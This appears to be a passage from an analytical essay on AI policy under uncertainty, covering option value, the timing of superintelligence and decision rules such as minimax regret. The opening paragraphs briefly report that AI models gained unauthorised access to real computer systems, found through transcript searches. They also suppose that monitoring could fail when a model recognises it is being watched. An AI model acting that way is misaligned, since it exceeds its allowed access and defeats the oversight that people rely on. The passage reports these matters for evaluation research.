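Tests of ability have a different weakness, since models can become too capable for them to measure. In June 2026 METR reported running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, these capabilities were getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

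Searches of past behaviour can miss things too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of tests for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The scan found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident later turned up among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

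Finding all four again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that a search is reliable. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors deliberately stress a model. If each method caught half of all dangerous models and their failures were independent, only one in eight dangerous models would go undetected. But if all three failed whenever a model recognised that it was being watched, half would go undetected.

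### Whether free information can hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before choosing. Whatever they find, they can still pick the option they would have picked without it, and they switch only if another option now has a higher expected value. The proof assumes that they update their probabilities correctly and that looking has no other effects. A study of export limits could violate the second assumption by prompting buyers to stockpile chips.

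Information can be worth having even when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. With the analyst's earlier range of 20% to 70%, learning whether the rival would build its own chip industry is worth 2 points at 20%, 5 points at 50% and 3 points at 70%. The ministers don't know the answer's exact value, but it is at least 2 points throughout the range, so they should get the answer if the downsides of doing so total 2 points or less.

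But Good's result can fail with such ranges. Suppose the rival is building a new chip plant, and past records give it exactly a 50% chance of opening late. An inspection agreement would gain the government 10 points if the plant opens late and lose it 6 points if the plant opens on time. The agreement has an expected value of 2 points, so the government should sign it.

Before the agreement is signed, an intelligence source offers to say whether the plant will be late. The source knows the answer and is either honest or a double agent who always says the opposite. The ministers can only put the chance that the source is honest between 20% and 70%. If the source says "late", the chance that the plant will be late becomes the chance that the source is honest, 20% to 70%, and the agreement's expected value runs from −2.8 to 5.2. If the source says "on time", the chance of lateness becomes 30%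 to 80%, and the expected value runs from −1.2 to 6.8.

Philosophers call this dilation, because the range of probabilities widens whatever the ministers hear. If they judge options by the worst admissible probability, they will refuse the agreement in both cases and lose an expected 2 points. They would therefore give up some points to avoid hearing the source. Maximality permits them to sign or refuse after hearing the source. Under either rule, they can avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to sign whatever the source says, much as Clara could avoid losing money by planning her trades.

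### Evidence from people with an interest in the result

Many sources want a particular decision, which can affect what they publish. Suppose a chip maker that favours licensed sales pays for three independent studies, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the most favourable. As with the optimizer's curse, picking the best of three overstates the advantage of licensed sales by about 8.5 points on average. If strict limits are actually 2 points better, the published study will typically put licensed sales about 6.5 points ahead. Ministers who thought it was the only study would then switch from strict limits to licensed sales, the worse policy.

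If the ministers knew that the company had picked the best of three studies, they could correct for it. Their main problem is that they don't know how many studies there were. They could require companies to register studies before starting them, or commission the research themselves.

Outside reviewers often depend on the organisation they are reviewing for evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much the conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

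The access still let METR form its own view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The value of that finding depends on what Anthropic or a regulator would do differently once a model crosses the threshold.

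A minister who wants licensed sales may also be biased, accepting the first study that favours licensing but asking for another whenever strict limits come out ahead. The value of another study depends on the size of the lead, not on which policy is ahead, so a 2-point lead justifies the same amount of research either way. Ministers can make this bias harder to hide by writing down, before a study begins, which results would make them change their policy.

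## Keeping later choices open

Ministers who write down which results would change their policy must still be able to change it when the results arrive, but some choices can't be undone. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, whatever it later learns about the species that lived there. When two options have equal expected values today but only one is reversible, the reversible one may be better if more information is coming, because it leaves room for a better-informed choice. Economists call this advantage option value.

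### The value of a year's wait

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in a 1974 paper on preserving the environment. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose irreversible options too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

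Suppose an irreversible step is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, while never taking it is worth 0. The step's expected value is also 0, so the two options tie. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the step is good or bad, but would reduce the possible gain or loss to 80. Half the time, the decision-maker would learn that the step is good, take it and gain 80. Otherwise they would decline it and get 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 40, compared with 0 for either taking the step now or giving it up for good.

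Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula for land that a government can either develop or preserve. If D and P are the future values of developing and preserving it, and E stands for expected value, then:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The first term is the government's expected payoff if it learns D and P before picking the better option. The second is its expected payoff if it has to choose using only the averages. The first term can never be smaller than the second, by Good's result about free information. In the example, D is +80 or −80 after the wait and P is 0, so the option value is 40 − 0 = 40.

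Waiting has value here even if the decision-maker isn't cautious. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. If they learned nothing during the year, the step would still have an expected value of 0 at the end of it, and waiting would gain nothing.

### When waiting stops paying

Real signals are less reliable. Suppose the signal that arrives during the year is right only 70% of the time. When it favours the step, taking the step is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 80, or 32. The signal favours the step half the time, so waiting is worth 16.

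The opportunity might also disappear during the year, for instance because a rival takes the step first. Suppose this would leave the decision-maker at −30. If p is the probability of losing the opportunity, waiting with the 70% signal is worth 16(1 − p) − 30p, which falls below zero once p passes about 35%. With a perfect signal, the threshold is about 57%.

| Chance of losing the choice | Value of waiting, signal always right | Value of waiting, signal right 70% of the time |
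|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 16 |
| 20% | 26 | 6.8 |
| 35% | 15.5 | −0.1 |
| 60% | −2 | −11.6 |

Even when nothing threatens the opportunity, a positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, answer a critic who had confused option value with the net benefit of holding back. Suppose the step is worth +180 or −20 with equal chance, and a year's delay again shrinks both figures by a fifth, to +144 and −16. Taking the step now is worth 80. Waiting a year is worth 72 with a perfect signal and 64 without one, so the option value is 8. Acting now is still better, because the delay loses 16 and the information recovers only 8. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in their original paper, writing that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

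Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. An oil company can't be sure what lies under the seabed until it drills exploratory wells. In the first example, suppose waiting reveals nothing, while taking a tenth of the step now reveals within a year whether the step is good. If it is good, the decision-maker gains 10 from the trial and 72 from completing the rest. If it is bad, they lose 10 and stop. The trial is worth 36 on average, compared with 0 for holding back.

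Fisher and Hanemann accept that such cases strengthen the argument for acting, but they think these cases are less common than they seem. Resolving uncertainty about environmental damage usually requires separate research, such as studies of a forest's plants, which scientists can do without felling the forest. A trial's value also depends on how much of the step it requires. If the decision-maker had to take 90% of the step to learn anything, the trial would be worth only 4 − 45 + 45, or 4.

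### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base their strategy for AI regulation on this kind of reasoning. They argue from four assumptions that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
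2. Nobody can say with any confidence what it will be capable of, what benefits and risks it will bring or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until transformative AI exists.

The fourth assumption separates this strategy from simply waiting. A government gains little from a year's delay if no one there can test a model or read a safety report, because it can't use the signal when it comes. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, but they mostly assert this and don't measure how long comparable agencies took.

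Many of the proposals would give governments better information. Developers would report sensitive information to a government office and publish the rest, and auditors would check whether developers follow their own safety plans. The law would protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. Governments would pay for more testing of advanced models and share the results with allies. They would also hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.

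Other proposals are meant to keep choices open. One is better security at AI companies, since a developer can't delay the release of a model that a foreign government has already stolen. Another is flexible definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model. An agency could have updated the threshold quickly, but changing it in the statute would have required a new bill.

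Winter and Bullock also oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove one such ban, which in its original form would have lasted ten years. Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace state rules with federal ones. This is a good use of option value, but if Congress rarely acts, it will also be slow to override a state law that turns out badly.

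### Whether preparation is nearly free

In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a "negligible" effect on innovation and that the main cost would be taxpayers' money. The post announcing the essay makes the weaker claim that such measures don't impose "significant costs on innovation".

The weaker claim is easier to defend. The best support for calling the cost "negligible" is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock say it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. But the email would cost little only if the company had already done the work it describes, and the other measures cost more. Winter and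 Bullock acknowledge that audits are more burdensome than reporting, that publishing trade secrets would harm innovation and that whistleblower laws could lead to frivolous lawsuits. Nobody has added up what the full package would cost a developer.

The argument still holds, however, if the measure slows innovation somewhat. In the two-period example, improving a signal from coin-toss accuracy to being right 70% of the time raises its value from 0 to 16 points. A measure that produced that improvement would be worth adopting even if it reduced innovation by 5 points.

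It is harder to accept that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures. Winter and Bullock reason that the stakes are so high that a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense many times over. But the same stakes also make a small chance of doing harm matter more, and a government that uses political capital on a reporting law may have less left for something better.

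A more basic objection is that governments may misuse the powers they build. The formula for option value can't give a negative number, but only because it assumes that whoever chooses later will have the same aims and choose well. Suppose a new power makes the 16-point gain possible, but there is a 15% chance that a later government abuses it, at a loss of 100 points. The power is then worth 0.85 × 16 − 0.15 × 100, or −1.4 points. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They expect the measures they do recommend to be much harder to abuse, and I agree that a government could do less harm by knowing how to test a model than by having the power to seize one.

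Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies might want a competent regulator, because without one, a sudden public demand for regulation could produce clumsy rules. One reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use a regulator's powers. The essay suggests if-then rules as a partial answer, since they take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Legislators would still have to choose the trigger while uncertain about the technology, but they could do so before a crisis.

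Any such law also needs time to pass and take effect. Winter and Bullock say that a bill from two US senators to set up federal evaluations of advanced AI had no serious chance of passing. If Congress did create an AI regulator in mid-2027, and most of its powers took 18 months to start, they would begin around the end of 2028, too late for a government that expects superhuman AI earlier that year. The fourth assumption could therefore matter even if building capacity takes closer to two years than to ten.

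### The price of waiting

Preparation and delay can do harm when they prolong an existing problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying very advanced AI could do a great deal of harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and such AI might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

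In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they can expect about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of failure, so x must be below about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, that limit drops to 33%.

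A launch could also be safer later. Bostrom next assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths from other causes during the delay. From his formula, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g) is the rate at which the risk declines.

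| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

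Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The second column shows the risk that remains at the model's best launch time. If safety improves by 10% a year, launching then still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone.

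These results depend heavily on how much people value the extra centuries. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, the break-even risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he gives less weight to each additional year of life, many of the delays lengthen, but the overall pattern doesn't change. Introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

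In the model so far, waiting improves the technology but doesn't reveal anything, so it has no option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Bostrom adds learning in a later version, where developers already have a system capable enough to launch but don't know whether its risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and riskier systems fail more often. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. This does better than any fixed launch date, provided the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when it fails.

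Safety work probably also goes fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. On these assumptions, a year's delay today is worth less than a year's delay between development and wide release.

### If future generations count

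The person-affecting view leaves out everyone who might live later, and including them changes the answer a great deal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the relevant downside of delay is this second risk, which is far lower than the rate at which individuals die.

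Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, a successful launch would remove it, and the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best time to launch is then after 38 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Bostrom's model gave 9.4 years for the same launch risk. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 1% a year instead, the best delay is 17 years. The 38-year and 17-year figures both assume that safety research keeps improving at the same rate for decades, which it may not.

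Even this approach doesn't require zero risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival would accept a higher risk, so making AI safer might simply encourage them to launch sooner.

In earlier work on the long-term future, Bostrom estimated that far more than 10²³ people could live if humanity settles space. On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people alive today. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* cites his estimate but disputes the conclusion that lowering extinction risk always outweighs faster progress. Anyone persuaded by DiGiovanni's argument about cluelessness would also doubt that people can estimate such effects at all.

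In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the person-affecting analysis even as a description of what people now alive want. He argues that most people would never accept a large chance of universal death in exchange for a thousand-year life, partly because they care about future generations. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that the choice of ethical view largely determines the answer. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

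His reply is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but it limits what a government can conclude from the results. Ministers who give some weight to future generations should expect to wait longer than his tables indicate. They should still count the deaths that waiting would cause, which are easy to overlook when arguing only from option value.

### Which choice is easier to undo

Delay can also be hard to reverse. Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. If the pause comes too early, people might see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban, progress could be dangerously abrupt when the ban ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, because there may always be a reason to put off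 the launch for another year.

The form of the pause affects these risks. If the leading developer voluntarily uses its lead to do more safety work, the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but officials may keep it too long. An international ban could prevent development from moving abroad, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue the work. These risks don't rule out a pause, but its designers have to plan how it will end.

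Economists have studied the same problem in environmental policy, where both acting and waiting can have effects that are hard to reverse. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observes that a government has a reason to wait, because it can't recover money that companies have spent on cleaner equipment, but also a reason to act, because it can't quickly remove pollution that has built up.

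In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and stops all emissions of a pollutant. Each ton does $20 of damage a year now, and after ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal chance. By a standard calculation, adopting the policy now is worth $500 million more than doing nothing. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage turns out to be high is worth another $87 million. This assumes that 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If only 1% does, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. A close choice between acting now and waiting therefore depends on which mistake would last longer, paying for a policy that turns out to be unnecessary or letting pollution build up.

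It can be hard to compare how long mistakes last. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree. Decision-makers can ask how much of an action's effects would fade if they stopped it, and how much of the rest they could actively undo. The same questions apply to doing nothing. For example, a developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back after that.

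If two options are otherwise tied, option value favours the one that is easier to reverse, which may be the one that requires action. Suppose a government thinks a fish stock is equally likely to be healthy or fragile. Fishing is worth +100 if the stock is healthy and −100 if it is fragile, because the stock would collapse for good. Closing the fishery permanently is worth 0. The stakes are the same as before, but now the irreversible step is doing nothing and letting fishing continue. Closing the fishery for a year while scientists survey the stock is worth 40, assuming that a healthy fishery would be worth 80 after the delay. If there is an even chance that officials would keep it closed whatever the survey found, the temporary closure is worth only 20.

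## Choosing by robustness or regret

Closing the fishery for a year was worth 40 only because the government gave even odds that the stock was healthy. Sometimes ministers can list what might happen but can't defend any odds. Dominitz and Manski divide such a decision into two steps in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026). The decision-maker first discards every clearly inferior option, then chooses among the rest. Almost everyone agrees on the first step. For the second, Dominitz and Manski think there are several reasonable rules and no uniquely best one.

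### Dominated options

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Suppose the value of each chip policy depends on whether AI progress stays fast or levels off. Besides strict limits and licensed sales, the government is considering a capped quota, which would let companies sell up to a fixed number of advanced chips abroad each year. The payoffs below are invented and include everything the government cares about.

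| Policy | Fast progress | Plateau | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 92 | 30 | 61 |
| Licensed sales | 50 | 68 | 59 |
| Capped quota | 72 | 49 | 60.5 |

None of these policies dominates another. The quota would dominate a badly run version worth 70 and 45, so ministers could reject that version without predicting AI progress.

This step is only as sound as the list of scenarios. A government that considered only fast progress would conclude that strict limits dominate every other option. Dominitz and Manski also warn against including scenarios that credible evidence has already ruled out, because those scenarios can make bad options look worth keeping.

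The three remaining policies are nearly tied. Strict limits have the highest average if the chance of fast progress is above about 49%, licensed sales if it is below about 46%, and the quota if it is in between. Ministers who think the chance is 50% can follow Claxton and choose strict limits, but those who have no basis for preferring an estimate of 50% to one of 45% need another rule.

### Maximin and minimax regret

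The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Here that is licensed sales, whose worst payoff is 50, compared with 49 for the quota and 30 for strict limits. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage, reviewing the book, objected that considering only the worst cases was too pessimistic, and suggested minimax regret.

A policy's regret in a scenario is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in that scenario. If progress is fast, the best payoff is 92, so the regret is 0 for strict limits, 42 for licensed sales and 20 for the quota. In a plateau, the best payoff is 68, and the regrets are 38, 0 and 19. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest. Here it is the quota, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 38 for strict limits and 42 for licensed sales. Dominitz and Manski find the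 rule appealing because it limits how far a choice can be from the best one available.

Maximin can be too cautious even for people who worry a lot about disasters. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a scenario in which every option turns out badly. Suppose a war might cut off the chip trade, leaving strict limits worth 6, the quota 5 and licensed sales 4. A planner using maximin would now choose strict limits to gain one or two points in a war, although they do 38 points worse than licensed sales in a plateau. A planner using minimax regret would still choose the quota, because no policy's regret in the war is more than 2.

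Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems. Each problem had three options and two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. Maximin led to an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret to 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely, and always chose the option with the lowest average cost, would do only slightly better, at 0.325. Minimax regret did well here, but the setting was very simple, with no scenario much worse or less likely than another.

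Ministers may also be able to narrow the odds to a range without settling on a single figure. If they put the chance of fast progress between 35% and 65%, maximality permits all three policies. Under a stricter rule, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call MaxMinEU in *Tough enough?*, ministers choose the policy whose lowest average within that range is highest. The result depends on how wide the range is.

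| Chance of fast progress | Lowest average, strict limits | Licensed sales | Capped quota | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 30 | 50 | 49 | Licensed sales |
| 20% to 70% | 42.4 | 55.4 | 53.6 | Licensed sales |
| 35% to 65% | 51.7 | 56.3 | 57.1 | Capped quota |
| Exactly 50% | 61 | 59 | 60.5 | Strict limits |

The top row is maximin and the bottom row is ordinary expected value. Each policy wins somewhere in the table, so ministers who use this rule have to defend the ends of their range instead of a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much weight. A policy would get no credit for doing very well in the middle of the range.

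### An option nobody chooses

Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, ending all controls, worth 10 if progress is fast and 100 if it plateaus. At even odds its average is 55, the lowest of the four, and it also ranks last under minimax regret.

| Policy | Regret if progress is fast | Regret in a plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Licensed sales | 42 | 32 | 42 |
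| Capped quota | 20 | 51 | 51 |
| No controls | 82 | 0 | 82 |

Under minimax regret, licensed sales are now the choice over the quota, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI progress or the three original policies. If parliament then ruled out ending controls, the choice would switch back to the quota.

The quota originally won because of the same effect. If strict limits and the quota were the only options, strict limits would win, with a largest regret of 19 against the quota's 20. The quota wins only when licensed sales are also an option, because they raise the best payoff in a plateau from 49 to 68.

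Adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others, a principle decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies it because it scores each option separately. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that the rule based on the lowest average satisfies it too. But minimax regret still violates it when the odds are narrowed to between 35% and 65%. If ministers compare the largest average regret within that range, they choose the quota from the original three policies but licensed sales once the fourth is added.

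This makes the rule easy to manipulate. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. For example, a supporter of strict limits could add to the original three options a reckless plan worth 120 if progress is fast and 10 in a plateau. The plan would not be chosen, because its largest regret would be 58, but strict limits would now have the smallest maximum regret, at 38.

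The danger is greatest when the people who propose options have a stake in the result. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner chooses among projects X, Y and Z, whose costs are independent of one another. The planner accepts both X and Y when they are the only projects on offer, but accepts only Y when Z is added. A rival firm could therefore get X rejected by proposing Z, even though Z would be rejected too.

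Minimax regret can also rank options in a circle. Suppose that, across three scenarios, the first policy is worth 0, 20 and 30; the second is worth 30, 0 and 20; and the third is worth 20, 30 and 0. When the policies are compared in pairs, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

Anderson and Zachary show that, with three or more options, any smooth enough rule that is based on regrets and satisfies the independence principle amounts to minimising average cost under some set of probabilities. Planners who use such a rule to avoid assigning probabilities are therefore still assigning them implicitly.

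Defenders of minimax regret reply that only some added options can change the choice. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the rule is immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because a seller puts a clearly worse version beside it. A dominated option doesn't raise the best payoff in any scenario, so adding one leaves the regret of every other option unchanged. The economist Jörg Stoye included a slightly stronger version of this property among eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on his work to give axioms for a version of the rule that stays consistent as evidence arrives.

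It can also be reasonable to care about an option one doesn't choose. In a plateau, ending controls would gain 100 points, so a quota that gains 49 wastes more of the opportunity than ministers had realised. But this argument is persuasive only if ending controls is a serious option, because ministers who would refuse it under any circumstances don't give up a chance to gain 100 points by choosing the quota.

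Ministers who use minimax regret should therefore remove options they would never accept before they calculate anything. They should then repeat the calculation, leaving out each losing option in turn, to check whether the winner depends on one of them. Anderson and Zachary also suggest comparing each policy with the median payoff in a scenario instead of the best, since one extreme option affects a median less. In the chip case, the quota wins under that version of the rule with or without the fourth policy.

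### The scenarios that decide

Britain has used minimax regret for large investments. In 2015 its electricity system operator had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Each extra megawatt cost £49,000, while the operator valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000. The operator considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter, and recommended the capacity with the smallest maximum regret.

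Anderson and Zachary found that just two of the 19 scenarios, both variations, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 made no difference as long as they stayed between these two extremes. Anderson and Zachary also prove that, under standard assumptions, at most two scenarios determine the result when planners choose a single quantity, and at most n + 1 do when they choose n quantities. The operator examined its scenarios more thoroughly in 2017, and that year's recommendation held up. But in 2021 a government-appointed expert panel still worried that the two deciding scenarios might be too extreme.

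When minimax regret is used to choose among separate projects, the result can depend on every scenario included. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which the rule rejects every project. If the planner drops any one scenario, the rule accepts at least one project, and the set it accepts differs depending on which scenario is dropped. A government may therefore have to argue about which scenarios to include, even if it adopted the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities.

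Anderson and Zachary propose a compromise in which planners judge only some of the relative odds. Planners might judge that each extreme variation is less likely than the main scenario it is based on. They then compare options by the worst average cost consistent with those judgements, so more scenarios affect the result and one far-fetched variation can't decide it alone. This seems better than pure minimax regret whenever planners can defend such comparisons, which are much easier to make than exact probability estimates.

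The rule's recommendation also depends on how a government groups its decisions. Suppose two ministries each consider the same precaution, which costs 3 if it proves unnecessary and prevents a loss of 4 if it proves necessary. If the ministries decide separately, each should take the precaution under the rule, because a regret of 3 is better than one of 4. If the government decides for both together, taking both precautions risks a regret of 6, taking neither risks 8, and taking just one risks only 4, so under the rule it should take only one, even though the two are identical.

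### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method for comparing policies when nobody can agree on a forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. A robust strategy does acceptably across a wide range of scenarios.

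Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method through an early study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

1. The analysts build a computer model and choose the policies to test. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and one another's later choices. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together.
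2. They generate many possible futures by varying the model's uncertain assumptions. For example, they allowed the effect of energy costs on economic growth to take a range of values. There were far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest.
3. They run every policy in every future and record its regret. To keep this manageable, Robalino and Lempert varied only the five assumptions that mattered most and fixed the others at their averages.
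4. They look for the conditions under which each policy does badly. The tax could do worse than the combined policy if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies benefited greatly from large-scale use or people learned about them by adopting them.
5. They search the full range of assumptions for futures that would overturn the result, then revise the policies or the set of futures and repeat the analysis.

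The revision step can help more than any rule for choosing from a fixed list. Suppose the government's analysts find that the quota does badly in fast progress because it lets a rival buy too many chips, and badly in a plateau because it restricts harmless sales. They could design a quota that tightens if AI progress stays fast and loosens if it slows. If the government can recognise which is happening in time, this policy might be worth 84 and 60 in the two scenarios. Its average at even odds would be 72, its worst payoff 60 and its largest regret 8. Adding it to the list would end the near-tie, because expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all choose it.

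RDM can bring probabilities back in at the end to show which ones would favour which policy. Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy was preferable if severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions in technology markets were both at least moderately likely. A similar map for the original chip policies would show strict limits winning above 49% and licensed sales below 46%. Advisers who disagree about AI could then see whether their disagreement affects the decision. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that policy analysis based on predictions often undermines trust when the future is this uncertain, and that methods like RDM could repair the debate between experts, officials and the public.

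*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that even if a government should choose the option with the highest expected value, calculating expected values may not be a good way to find it. A full probability model of a very uncertain problem is expensive, and consultants often refuse to build one because they don't think it would be reliable. A complicated model can also forecast badly because it fits its limited data too closely. The paper's example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century when climate models could not reliably predict local conditions. The project used ideas from the kind of analysis described in this section alongside traditional methods.

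This is a good practical argument, but there is little evidence that RDM leads to better results in the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new for anyone to have observed the long-term effects of decisions made with it. Existing evaluations mostly cover how people use the tools and what they think of them. Evidence that traditional forecasts often fail doesn't show that RDM does better.

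### Hidden probabilities

People who use RDM often say that a robust policy does well in most plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that "most" brings in the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. Counting futures gives each one the same weight, which looks very much like giving each the same probability.

Suppose a chip policy is satisfactory if it is worth at least 60. Analysts who describe three kinds of plateau and one kind of fast progress will find licensed sales satisfactory in three of the four scenarios and strict limits in only one. If they describe one kind of plateau and three of fast progress, the scores are reversed. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because describing the same scenario twice doesn't change a policy's worst payoff or largest regret.

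Even minimax regret can be equivalent to assigning probabilities to the scenarios. With only two options and two scenarios, it always picks the same option as averaging the outcomes with equal weight on each scenario. If one option is better by 40 in the first scenario and worse by 30 in the second, it has both the smaller maximum regret (30 rather than 40) and the higher average.

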